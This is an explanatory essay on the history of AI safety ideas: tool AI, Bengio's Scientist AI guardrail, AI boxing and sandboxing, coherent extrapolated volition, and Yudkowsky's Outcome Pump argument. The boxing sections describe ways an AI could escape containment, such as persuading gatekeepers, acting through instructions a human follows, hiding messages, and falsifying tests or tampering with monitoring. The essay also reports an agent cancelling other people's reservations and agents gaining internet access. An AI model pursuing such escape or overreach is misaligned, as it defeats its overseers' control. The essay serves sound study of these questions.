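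Companies have moved from selling AI that answers questions to selling AI that takes actions, much as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that developers are making their models into agents because users want them. In September 2026, Raghavan and Schneier used Bostrom's word "genies" for these agents in *AIs as Modern Genies*. In one of their cases, an agent got its user into a full gym class by finding out how to cancel other people's reservations.

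Neither side fully predicted what happened. Karnofsky thought that general AI would arrive as a tool, and for a few years it more or less did. Models learned to translate, write programs and answer medical questions mostly by predicting existing text, without choosing actions in the world. This should have surprised anyone who thought such general ability required an agent. But Gwern had found the idea of planners hidden inside tools mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents. A model that predicts what people write also has to predict what people with goals write, so the distinction between tool and agent may blur even before anyone connects the model to a command line.

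### The tool under new names

The recommendation to build AI as a tool has lasted longer than the term "tool AI". Drexler set out his proposal for many limited services in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, which gives language translation as an example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) explains that Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo were different systems, and that nobody had a reason to build one program that did both jobs. Language models have weakened this part of the case, since one model now translates, writes code and does much else. The other part, that a service needs no aims beyond its task, does not depend on having a separate system for each job.

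The AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook from 2024, recommends "specialized, non-agentic AI systems". The phrase combines Drexler's separate services with Karnofsky's machine that does not act. So the proposal still appears in a current textbook, but a student would have trouble finding the 2012 dispute by searching for those words.

Some alignment writers now call the genie by a plainer name, "task-based AGI", meaning an AI that carries out orders of limited scope with limited effort. Researchers who found the distinction useful sometimes avoided the word "genie" because it sounded unprofessional, which may have kept it from spreading.

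The most ambitious successor to the tool is Scientist AI, which the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They want a system that explains the world and does not try to please people or imitate them. One part, the world model, generates theories that could account for the data. The other, an inference machine, uses those theories to answer questions. It does not commit itself to the likeliest theory. It averages over all of them:

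P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose there are two theories of how a drug works. One has a 70 per cent chance of being right and implies a 1 per cent risk of serious harm. The other has a 30 per cent chance of being right and implies a 40 per cent risk. A system that used only the likelier theory would report a risk of 1 per cent. Weighting each theory by its probability gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 12.7 per cent, and a doctor would probably want more tests.

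Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI to help scientists, including those who work on AI safety, and as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and block it if the probability is above a set limit. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

Most of the objections from 2012 to 2016 apply to this design too. Nobody can list every theory of the world, so a neural network has to approximate the average, and Bostrom's worry about what a powerful search may produce then applies to the network. A forecast that people read can change what happens, as it did for the 26 companies, unless the designers deal with that separately. Gwern's economic argument also applies, because a laboratory that wants experiments done may prefer a system that does them.

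The guardrail is a partial answer to Gwern, because companies can use it without giving up agents. It also changes the proposal, since an agent with a guardrail is still an agent, and its safety depends on how well the guardrail detects harm in plans nobody has seen before. If the limit is too strict, the guardrail will block useful work and customers will want it switched off. Karnofsky had hoped that tools would make agents unnecessary, but Bengio and colleagues have to plan for a world that already uses agents.

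## Did AI boxing disappear or change its name?

Boxing would make an oracle safer, and people can also box any other AI they don't yet trust. Between 1993 and 2014, several of the best-known writers on AI risk concluded that a box could not hold a superintelligence for long. They objected much less to isolating a weaker system during testing, which is now ordinary practice and is called sandboxing. Newcomers now mostly hear the conclusion about superintelligence.

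### A prisoner with plenty of time

In 1986 Eric Drexler suggested that people could confine machines cleverer than themselves and study the output safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, answered that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only a limited data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

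At that speed, a prisoner lives through a year in about half a minute of the masters' time. The prisoner is no wiser than an ordinary person, so Vinge's argument needs only a fast machine. But if a master takes one minute to read a message, the prisoner waits almost two years for the reply. The prisoner can plan each message with enormous care but gets few chances to find out what works, and the masters can limit even a very fast thinker by accepting only ten messages. The advice also helps the prisoner only if the masters follow it without seeing what it will lead to.

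Vinge had a different objection to building rules like Asimov's into the machine. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour people who built machines without them. This objection applies equally to a box, and it has held up better than the prisoner argument.

### Two hours in a chat channel

By 2002 Yudkowsky had often heard people say that nothing an AI typed could make them release it. In *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to a mailing list, he announced that he had tested this on two of them. He played the AI, and the other person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. They talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. He offered Nathan Russell $10 in March and David McFadzean $20 in July if they kept the AI contained, but both let it out.

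Yudkowsky then wrote rules for future games. The gatekeeper may refuse to release the AI for any reason, or for none, but has to keep talking. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one and decide how any test of the cure turns out. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the result.

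He played three more games, against people who had offered to pay if he succeeded. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* also mentions 26 games by Justin Corwin, who set no time limit and approached the gatekeepers himself. Corwin too got out often but not always. People still play, as *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* shows.

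Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that sceptics could not read one and decide that they would have resisted. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they count against anyone who feels sure that they can't be persuaded, since some people who felt sure gave in to a mere human within an evening. They are much weaker evidence about a gatekeeper who believes that releasing the AI could kill everyone, because the players knew that nobody was in danger. The person playing the AI might have exploited this by arguing, for instance, that a surprising defeat would make the public take AI risk seriously. The rules exclude such real-world considerations, and Yudkowsky says he followed them even before he wrote them down, but nobody else can check.

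Yudkowsky's account of the stakes has also changed. In a footnote to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from If Anyone Builds It, he recalls that the gatekeeper staked $20, that he staked nothing himself, and that the gatekeeper paid. His 2002 page has the money going from him to the gatekeeper. Gatekeepers did put up the money in the later games, but he had described those offers as thousands of dollars. The slip doesn't affect who won, but it shows that a founder can misremember an event he wrote up at the time.

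The game also assumes a weak security arrangement, in which one guard decides alone. Yudkowsky suggested trying a committee but had no time to do it himself. If *n* guards must all agree to a release, and the AI has the same independent chance *p* of persuading each one, its chance of getting out is *p<sup>n</sup>*. Yudkowsky won three games out of five. At that rate (*p* = 0.6), he would get past three guards about 22 per cent of the time and ten guards less than 1 per cent of the time. A machine with *p* = 0.99 would get past ten guards about 90 per cent of the time. Real guards are also not independent, since an argument that persuades one may persuade the rest.

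*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* quotes a similar proposal by the American research organisation RAND, under which bypassing a control would require several people to act together. The commentary also calls containment a "long lost paradigm" and suggests that Yudkowsky's games may have helped turn the early AI safety community away from it and towards alignment. That is plausible, but confirming it would require letters or posts from people who changed their minds.

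### The argument without the persuasion

The case against boxing doesn't need a gatekeeper who gives in. In a more general form it goes like this:

1. People build an AI to get something from it, so its outputs have to change what people do.
2. When they act on its most valuable outputs, people will not fully understand what they are doing.
3. The AI has aims that conflict with theirs, and it can choose outputs that serve those aims once people act on them.
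4. Its outputs therefore let it pursue its own aims outside the box, whether or not anybody releases it.

*If Anyone Builds It* illustrates this with an AI that is allowed to talk only to a woman called Alice. It tells her how to build a technology that no human could have designed. She follows instructions she can't understand, so the AI can act in the physical world through her.

The first premise holds for any useful system, including one that forecasts the weather. The second is often true of ordinary software, because checking takes time and people skip it. People could usually check a weaker system's output if they had to, by testing the code or asking another expert, but the argument assumes that nobody can check a superintelligence's output. The third premise depends most on superintelligence. A weaker system might have bad aims, but to carry them out through Alice it would have to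 predict what she will do and hide a working plan in the instructions.

Even for a superintelligence, the second premise doesn't cover every useful answer. A box could have a simple program at its exit that checks mathematical proofs and prints only "valid" or "invalid". Mathematicians could choose a theorem and learn that it was true without reading anything the AI had written. They would have to trust the checking program, and they wouldn't get a cure for cancer this way, but the AI would be useful without being able to send them whatever text it chose.

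In Computerphile's educational video *AI? Just Sandbox it*, transcribed by VoiceTube, the speaker says that a properly contained superintelligence "may as well just be a rock". He then corrects this by granting that designers can often give up some effectiveness to get some safety. If so, there are useful boxes between full containment and none, and the question is how much effectiveness each one gives up.

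### From a leakproof world to a laboratory

The philosopher David Chalmers started out more hopeful than Vinge. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of a talk, he proposed letting AI evolve in a simulated world that people would create and watch. He thought this was the most likely and safest route to superintelligence. One of his rules was "no red pills", after the film *The Matrix*, where a red pill gets people out of a simulation.

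In 2010 Chalmers argued that a leakproof singularity was impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI that people observe already affects them, and there is little reason to build one that nobody observes. He cited Yudkowsky's games. He also argued that information must not leak in, because a superintelligence with access to human texts could model our psychology and behave in whatever way would make us release it. He still wanted the first AIs to begin in virtual worlds, where people would probably have some time to study them. Developers of language models abandoned his condition about human texts from the start, since they train their models on those texts.

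In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) turned Chalmers's question into a computer security problem, the "AI confinement problem". He classified ways of communicating with an AI by how much information they let through, looked for questions that were safe to ask, and designed a protocol to stop the AI from hiding messages in innocent-looking answers. He claimed only that better confinement "might delay" the harm. Two years later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* similarly treated isolation as at best a supplement to giving the AI the right goals.

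Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy then proposed a more modest use for the box. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) starts from the expectation that prudent developers will test an AI thoroughly before they use it. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they agree with the critics that containment is no long-term solution. They want it so that researchers can find out whether an AI is safe, since a dangerous one might falsify the tests or tamper with the monitoring even on a computer disconnected from the internet.

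They also found that the long debate about persuasion had been accompanied by little work on security. Yampolskiy had studied how to limit what an AI could tell its operators, but they wrote that essentially nobody had worked on keeping it from hacking its way out. Every major isolation product they examined had had critical flaws within the previous two years. They recommended using several dissimilar barriers, so that one flaw would not open the whole system, and three levels of containment, from light to heavy. They also worried that researchers whose tools didn't run inside the container might disable part of it to get their work done.

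Babcock and colleagues treat "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as the same thing, and call what they want to build "sandboxing software". In computer security, a sandbox is a place to run a program that isn't yet trusted, often to see what it does. A box was supposed to hold a superintelligence while people used it. The word "sandboxing" suited the new purpose, which was to hold a system while people examined it.

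### What newcomers read now

Knowledge (XXG)'s *AI capability control* is a copy of an online encyclopedia article as it stood in 2024. It defines an "AI box" as an isolated computer system with heavily restricted channels and gives Yudkowsky's games their own section. It credits Yampolskiy with the idea of running the AI inside a virtual machine (software that imitates a separate computer), as one might run a possible virus.

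By autumn 2026 the article's editors had changed the definition to "AI sandbox" and added a comparison with a virtual machine, but the next sentence still explained the purpose of "an AI box". The games now appeared only as an external link. The main text still mentioned Yampolskiy, but only for his doubt that such methods can hold a very intelligent system. One article is weak evidence about a field, and a single volunteer may have made the change. But the leftover sentence suggests that whoever made it took the two terms to mean the same thing.

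Introductions written by people in AI safety mostly still use the word "boxing". *Why can't we just "put the AI in a box"*, an answer for beginners, says that there is nothing wrong with boxing as such and that it is safer than letting an AI roam free, but that it may not be safe enough. It gives the example of prisoners who escape or run drug empires from their cells. It adds that humans have "experimentally" talked other humans into letting them out, and calls this "spooky". A beginner would not learn from this that Yudkowsky lost two of his five games, or that he had declined to call the results more than anecdotes.

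On the book's website, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares now call the idea "rather quaint". They still think a box would fail, but they first argue that developers won't use one, because an AI that can read email and browse the web makes more money. This is Vinge's point about competition, and it applies even without superintelligence. They concede that companies sometimes limit what an AI's code can do, but say that people regularly break those limits. In September 2026 the *New York Times* discussed a case in which several OpenAI agents had gained access to the internet.

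Boxing has therefore had two of the four possible fates. Introductions still present it as a mistaken way to use a superintelligence safely. They explain why they reject it well enough for a student to judge the argument, though they rarely mention how much that argument depends on superintelligence. Boxing also seems to survive under another name as a way to test systems that nobody yet trusts.

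The renaming is less certain than it looks in the encyclopedia. Programmers already ran untrusted code in sandboxes, and would probably have put AI agents there even if Vinge and Yudkowsky had never written about confinement. Vinge answered Drexler, Chalmers cited Yudkowsky, and Yampolskiy took up Chalmers's problem, so the older debate's influence is documented up to 2017. A company's security plan that cited any of them would connect that debate to present practice.

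## Why did coherent extrapolated volition leave the syllabus?

Unlike boxing, which was a plan for limiting an AI, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was a plan for an AI that nobody could limit. Yudkowsky expected such an AI to shape the whole future, and he did not want its programmers to choose that future for everyone. In 2004 he proposed that the AI act on what humanity would want if it were better informed. Critics found serious gaps in the idea but did not refute it. Yudkowsky later postponed CEV until after a first, more limited AI had been built, and most researchers turned to the easier problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants.

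### What Fred wants

Yudkowsky's 2001 treatise described a Friendly AI whose main goal was to become friendlier and that would use experience to refine its idea of friendliness. Burden and colleagues present CEV as his next step, an answer to the question of which values a powerful AI should have.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) called the ideal goal the easiest part of Friendly AI to explain, but not the most urgent. The hard part was building a goal system that would not wipe out humanity by accident. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky feared that people would argue about the ideal goal because it was more fun than the mathematics, so he banned speculation on his mailing list about what CEV would produce, except by people who had donated to his institute. A $10 donation allowed 48 hours of speculation,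 and $1,000 allowed it "until the Singularity".

CEV starts from the difference between a decision and a volition. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, while his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. The definition of CEV extends this idea to all of humanity in one long sentence, which Yudkowsky called poetic. It describes what we would wish under these conditions:

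1. If we "knew more". Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
2. If we "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
3. If we "were more the people we wished we were". Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the killing is not part of his volition.
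4. If we "had grown up farther together". The AI should predict how people would develop while living and arguing with one another, because nobody grows up alone in a padded cell.
5. Where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". If the prediction depends on choices that humanity has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open.
6. Where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere". The AI acts on broad agreement, but it does more than count heads. A strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of people might offset a weak, confused wish of 60 per cent.

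The last two clauses give people a say in how the procedure works. An alcoholic who wishes he didn't want to drink could have that craving left out, and the procedure could rewrite or replace itself if people would want it to.

The AI would make these predictions from models of people's minds. It would also have to track how uncertain each prediction was, how far a person's wishes contradicted one another, and how hard the predicted wish would be to explain to the person as they are now. If the uncertainty and contradictions grew too great, the AI was to set the problem aside and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

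Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for people's future selves to stop something than to start it. If our very distant selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we could not understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably keep anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Within two days of writing these rules, he demoted them from the core of the proposal to optional extras. He left both versions in the text and warned that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005.

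He also meant CEV to be only a starting point. The AI would work out what humanity would want, and that could mean replacing CEV with a world government, a few background rules that work like laws of nature, a different AI or nothing at all.

### Three neighbours and a well

Suppose three neighbours jointly own a plot of land with an old well. None of them knows that the water contains arsenic.

| Neighbour | Wish for the well now | Wish for the well after extrapolation | Wish for the land, before and after |
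|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Keep drinking from it | Close it | An orchard |
| Ben | Fill it in, to annoy Ana | Close it | A workshop |
| Carla | Leave it for whoever buys the land | Close it before anyone buys | Houses, for the money |

Ana changes her mind as soon as she learns about the arsenic. Ben's wish stays the same, but his reason for it changes. He is ashamed of his spite, and without it he would have left the well alone until he heard about the poison. Carla learns the same fact and, after long talks with Ana about her children, cannot bear to let a buyer's family drink the water. All three extrapolated wishes agree, so the AI acts, perhaps just by telling them what is in the well.

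Learning more about soil, carpentry and house prices does not settle what to do with the land, because the three neighbours want different things from it. CEV gives no answer here, so they have to work it out themselves. Cases of partial agreement are harder. If Ben came round to a mild preference for the orchard while Carla still badly needed the money, the AI would need to know how much agreement is enough to act on. Burden and colleagues list this among the questions that Yudkowsky left open.

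### Bostrom's alternatives

Ten years later Bostrom made CEV the main example in chapter thirteen of *Superintelligence*. He called the general approach indirect normativity. Pablo's online reference entry *Indirect normativity* explains it as specifying an AI's values by pointing to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

Bostrom argues for an indirect approach because no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Programmers who chose a theory would probably make a permanent mistake. He also hoped that CEV would give people less reason to fight over the first superintelligence. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both accept it, since each expects that better-informed people would agree with him. At least one of them is mistaken, so their agreement is most likely to last while nobody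 knows the result.

He compared CEV with two more demanding targets. Under "moral rightness", the AI would do whatever is morally right and use its greater intelligence to find out what that is. Nobody would have to decide whose wishes count or how much agreement is enough, and the AI would behave well even if humanity's extrapolated wishes turned out to be cruel. But the right action might be terrible for us. If pleasure is all that matters morally, the AI might turn everything within reach, including our brains, into machinery that produces pleasant experiences more efficiently.

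"Moral permissibility" is meant to give people's wishes some influence. The AI would choose the morally permissible action that humanity's CEV prefers, and it would shut down if the instruction had no clear meaning. This helps only if morality permits several actions. If morality always demands the best outcome, the two targets are the same. Bostrom pointed out that sparing the Milky Way would still leave about a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. A strict maximiser would take our galaxy anyway, for a gain of roughly one part in a hundred billion. Bostrom said he would rather keep the galaxy, even if that meant acting somewhat less morally.

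CEV also resembles older ideas in philosophy. Ideal observer theories explain "right" as what a fully informed and impartial judge would approve of. In their work on machine ethics and the intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Helm recommended similar theories, in which value depends on what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

### Would the wishes agree, and whose would they be?

Some critics doubt that people's extrapolated wishes would agree on much. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a certain mathematical game ends. Yudkowsky had already addressed this doubt in 2004, arguing that many disagreements come from false beliefs, poor reasoning or impulses that people regret. He added that the opposing hatreds of hostile groups cancel out, while goodwill towards everyone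 adds up. If the extrapolated wishes still agreed on nothing, the AI was to conclude that humanity has no collective wish of this kind, and stop.

This makes disagreement safe, but it may leave a very powerful machine with little to do. Yudkowsky accepted that. He expected CEV to provide "emergency first aid", such as preventing extinction, and to leave the rest to people.

The result also depends on how the AI extrapolates. One parent would send a child to university to become wiser, and another would send the child to church. Ana might come to share Ben's love of carpentry if she spent ten years talking mostly to him, or Carla's interest in housing if she spent them talking mostly to Carla. Yudkowsky answered that the first procedure only has to be good enough to improve itself. But he admitted that different starting procedures might settle on different final ones, and said he could accept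 that as long as the result was a nice place to live. This does little to answer someone who prefers one of the other results.

He did try to limit the programmers' freedom to pick a result they liked. He would let them try perhaps three definitions of what humanity wants, which would give them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. A team that needed sixteen tries would have four bits, and he thought it should give up and rethink its whole approach.

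Deciding whose wishes count is harder still. Yudkowsky included every living person, because he considered programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no extra vote. But he called it a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would be selfish at heart and vote to exclude the other 20 per cent, or to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings. A list of rights would prevent this, but he thought the programmers who wrote it would be taking over the world. His only safeguard was a "Last Judge", one person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome.

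Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article mainly by Yudkowsky, goes further by giving the extrapolated wishes of the AI's builders a veto over humanity's. After a veto, the AI runs the procedure again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if given the power. If the second result is vetoed too, the AI shuts down. This would stop the torturers, but it gives the builders a privilege that CEV was supposed to deny them.

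In a comment on the article, one reader pointed out that giving everyone alive an equal share is only one of many ways to divide influence. A rich person might suggest dividing it by current wealth and power, a traditionalist might include the dead, and a parent of many children might include future generations. Equal shares would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Yudkowsky added sections to the article in reply, arguing that the living are the simplest group to agree on and the only people who can object.

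In 2023 he conceded a further problem, which he credited to Thomas Cederborg. The article had suggested that extrapolated people might bargain, as in a parliament, using a model of Bostrom's. In that model, if the talks fail, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose a good future is worth 1 to everybody, an empty one 0 and hell −100, and 1 per cent of people sincerely want hell for the rest. For the other 99 per cent, failed talks are then worth

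0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other 99 per cent would be better off with an empty future than with hell, so the 1 per cent can demand almost everything in return for not creating hell. The example defeats one way of combining people's wishes, though other ways might avoid the problem. But Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who could miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to carry out CEV.

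Finally, nobody can compute what billions of people would want after years of reflection. Yudkowsky thought a rough answer would do. The AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something, without being able to predict what any one of them would want. Bostrom observed that we can already make some sensible guesses, such as that humanity would surely prefer a future of rich and happy lives to one spent sitting on stools in a dark room, in pain. Neither reply removes the worry that a detailed enough model of a person might be a person who can suffer, a problem Yudkowsky asked readers to raise with him again in a year.

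CEV's defenders can say that such objections take the proposal too literally. Burden and colleagues describe it "more as a design philosophy than a blueprint for implementation". The 2004 text partly supports them, since Yudkowsky warned that it described what he wanted and not how to do it. But he also called it a description of his current plans, and imagined programmers coding and adjusting the first version over several years. The defenders' reply is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can write the program, but a much weaker one to the question of whose wishes count, because even a design philosophy has to specify whom the machine is for.

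### From humanity's wishes to the operator's

Paul Christiano, who had tried to formalise indirect normativity in 2012, later distinguished ambitious from narrow value learning. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* explains that in the ambitious kind, an AI learns what you want in the very long run. It could go on pursuing your goals after your death or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the sort of civilisation people would want. CEV is about as ambitious as value learning can be. In the narrow kind, an AI learns, for example, that you are trying to schedule an appointment, and helps you do it.

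Christiano thought it unclear how to solve the ambitious problem even with unlimited computing power, since people have no settled views on matters such as which creatures matter morally. The narrow problem looked manageable, but a clever machine will eventually make better long-term plans than people can, and someone has to decide what those plans should achieve. He answered that an AI could also learn narrow goals such as keeping people in control of their machines and helping them understand what they want, so that people could take their time over the larger question.

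Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. By this definition, an AI that buys apples because it wrongly believes you want them is still aligned. Christiano separated alignment from "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy", and most of CEV belongs to those two problems. MIRI had earlier used "aligned" for machines that reliably pursue beneficial goals. Christiano recalled that he adopted the word in 2017 after an email discussion with people at MIRI, and that he had probably misunderstood what they meant by it.

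Christiano did not insist that "alignment" was the right name for his problem, but others adopted his definition. In November 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* defined the problem as creating agents that act on their users' intentions, and proposed training a model of those intentions from users' feedback. A month later, in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll found that the term had no single accepted meaning and reported that Christiano's definition had gained "a decent amount of traction". By his 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano was using the more exact term "intent alignment".

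Training on feedback has none of CEV's idealising conditions. In RLHF, people compare answers using the knowledge and character they have that day. If Fred were one of them and hadn't yet opened box B, he would mark down a model that gave it to him.

Researchers also began to ask how to make a mistaken goal less dangerous. Taylor and colleagues (2016) included work on tolerating such mistakes, as well as work on specifying values, in their agenda for machine-learning research at MIRI. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility fits badly with CEV, because Yudkowsky had forbidden programmers to steer a running CEV. They could still switch it off, but they would eventually have to give up that power too.

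The question of which values to choose moved to a smaller literature. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel compared several possible targets, including a user's instructions and intentions, informed preferences, interests and moral values. CEV is closest to informed preferences. Gabriel preferred to look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. This keeps Yudkowsky's concern with fairness without requiring a machine to predict what people would become.

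An introduction to alignment can now leave out the question of what an AI's goals should be. CeSIA's *AGI Safety*, a chapter of an online textbook, does not list answering it among the main goals of alignment research. The chapter's list includes specifying goals without unintended side effects, overseeing very capable systems, and developing better theories of ideas such as corrigibility.

### Put off by its own author

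In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on a complicated target. He writes that the first advanced AI should probably be a "Task AGI", or genie, and that CEV might be what everyone in the project agrees to build second.

Yudkowsky's reasons are practical. CEV would act on its own with no end point, and its definition refers back to itself. Even "know more" is hard to define without already knowing what people value. The AI would therefore have to learn to follow instructions as people mean them before anyone could tell it to carry out CEV. Yudkowsky thought this was far too much to get right on the first attempt, especially if advanced AI was twenty years away or less. In his 2023 note, he added that unenhanced humans probably never should have attempted CEV, even with a long time to think.

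*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, a 2024 post, adds that developers will probably build their first very capable systems to follow instructions, because this avoids specifying human values and lets people correct mistakes as they go. Companies also have a commercial reason to do this, since customers pay for software that does what they ask.

So CEV was postponed more than refuted. Yudkowsky still describes it as the ideal use of a superintelligence for anyone sure they could align it perfectly. The strongest objection, that different ways of extrapolating lead to different futures, remains unanswered, but it applies to almost any attempt to improve on people's present wishes. The dispute is irrelevant to a developer deciding how to train next year's chatbot, which may be why course authors omit it, though none of the courses that dropped or never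 assigned CEV includes an explanation. Having an AI follow its operator also leaves out everyone else, the problem that first led Yudkowsky to CEV.

### Asking people instead of predicting them

The idea keeps coming up, sometimes from people who have not heard of it. *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"* proposes giving a language model roughly the instruction in its title. A commenter congratulated the author on reinventing CEV for a single person. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on what principles should govern a superintelligence, discusses CEV among earlier attempts and their limitations.

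Other projects share CEV's aim of finding what many people could agree on, but they ask people directly. One was the American vote on principles for Constitutional AI. Another was in August 2025, when OpenAI compared its rules for model behavior with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some of the rules. Such surveys record what people think now, like Ana's wish to keep drinking from the well.

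Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman came closer to extrapolation in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how a model should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. The chatbot asked what each person cared about in that situation. Participants then saw pairs of values and judged whether someone who moved from the first to the second had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a map of which values participants considered wiser than others. About 89 per cent of participants thought the result fair, even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest.

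This resembles Yudkowsky's clause about becoming more the people we wish we were, except that people make the judgments themselves instead of a machine predicting them. It needs no model of anyone's brain, and participants can see and dispute each step. But they can recognise only the kinds of growth that already make sense to them. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to find moral errors that almost nobody notices yet, as most people once failed to notice that slavery was wrong. A vote among the people who make such an error may not reveal it.

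## How are the arguments about wishes and genies retold after language models?

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out people's values for itself partly because he doubted that anyone could write them down. His best-known argument for that doubt is a 2007 story about a burning building. Since 2023 people in the field have argued about what the story was meant to prove. Many readers had taken it as a prediction that machines would misinterpret our requests, but language models usually interpret them correctly.

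People who discuss the story often confuse three claims: that people cannot write their values down completely enough for a machine to follow safely, that an AI will not understand those values, and that an AI will understand them but not be motivated by them. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

### A wish to get your mother out

In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), your elderly mother is inside the burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't reach her. But you have an Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time unless the outcome you want occurs. If an outcome *o* would normally have probability *P(o)*, and you give it a reset probability *r(o)*, your chance of ending up with it is proportional to

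*P(o)* × (1 − *r(o)*)

For a fair coin, a reset probability of 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails makes tails 99 times as likely as heads.

The pump does not accept requests in English, so you hold up a photograph for its scanners to identify your mother and set the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has a Regret Button, and any future in which you press it is almost certain to be reset, so a burning beam falls on you before you can reach the button.

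If you wish for your mother to be out of a burning building and forbid explosions, she may fall from a window and break her neck. You would also have to rule out a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire, and decide how badly burned she may be and whether the family dog may die to save her. Yudkowsky compares adding these conditions one by one to programming a computer to play chess by storing a move for every possible position. He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

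He measures the size of that morality by its Kolmogorov complexity, *K(V)*, the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce all your judgments, *V*. *K(V)* is finite because a brain is finite, but he thinks it is large. Arbital's *Complexity of value* illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty and friendship. Most of them are hard to define in a way that separates the valuable cases from the worthless ones, so their definitions would not fit on a page of Python code. This is an intuition, because a proof would require agreement on what makes anything valuable.

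The Outcome Pump story is about how hard it is to write a wish down. The Pump has no mind, so the story can't show that an intelligent machine would misunderstand its owner.

### How much does one missing value cost?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single value could ruin the future. He imagined a mind that has almost all of our values but does not dislike repetition, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind enjoys the feeling of having made a discovery or found a perfect lover, but does not care whether it has done either. A third example is a machine that makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them.

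Whether leaving out one value is fatal depends on how the values combine. Suppose an AI has twelve units of effort to divide among three goods, and its designers forgot to tell it about the third.

| Split | Value if the goods multiply (*xyz*) | Value if their square roots add up (√*x* + √*y* + √*z*) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 (the best split) | 64 | 6 |
| 6, 6, 0 (the AI's choice) | 0 | 4.90 |
| Loss | 100% | about 18% |

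If total value is the product of the goods, each good is worthless without the others, as friendship might be in a world without consciousness. If it is instead the sum of their square roots, each good is worth something by itself, and the AI's mistake loses significant value but not all of it.

With a hundred goods instead of three, forgetting one still eliminates all the value if the goods are multiplied together, but only about half a per cent of it if their square roots are added. Values can therefore be very complex without being fragile. Even in the additive case, though, the loss can be much larger if the forgotten good can fall below zero. For example, an AI that ignores suffering might create a great deal of it.

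Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He wrote that more than one possible omission would destroy all value, but not that every omission would. Leaving out consciousness is his most convincing example. His example of a repeated experience is less convincing, because someone could reasonably think that an excellent experience is still worth something the millionth time.

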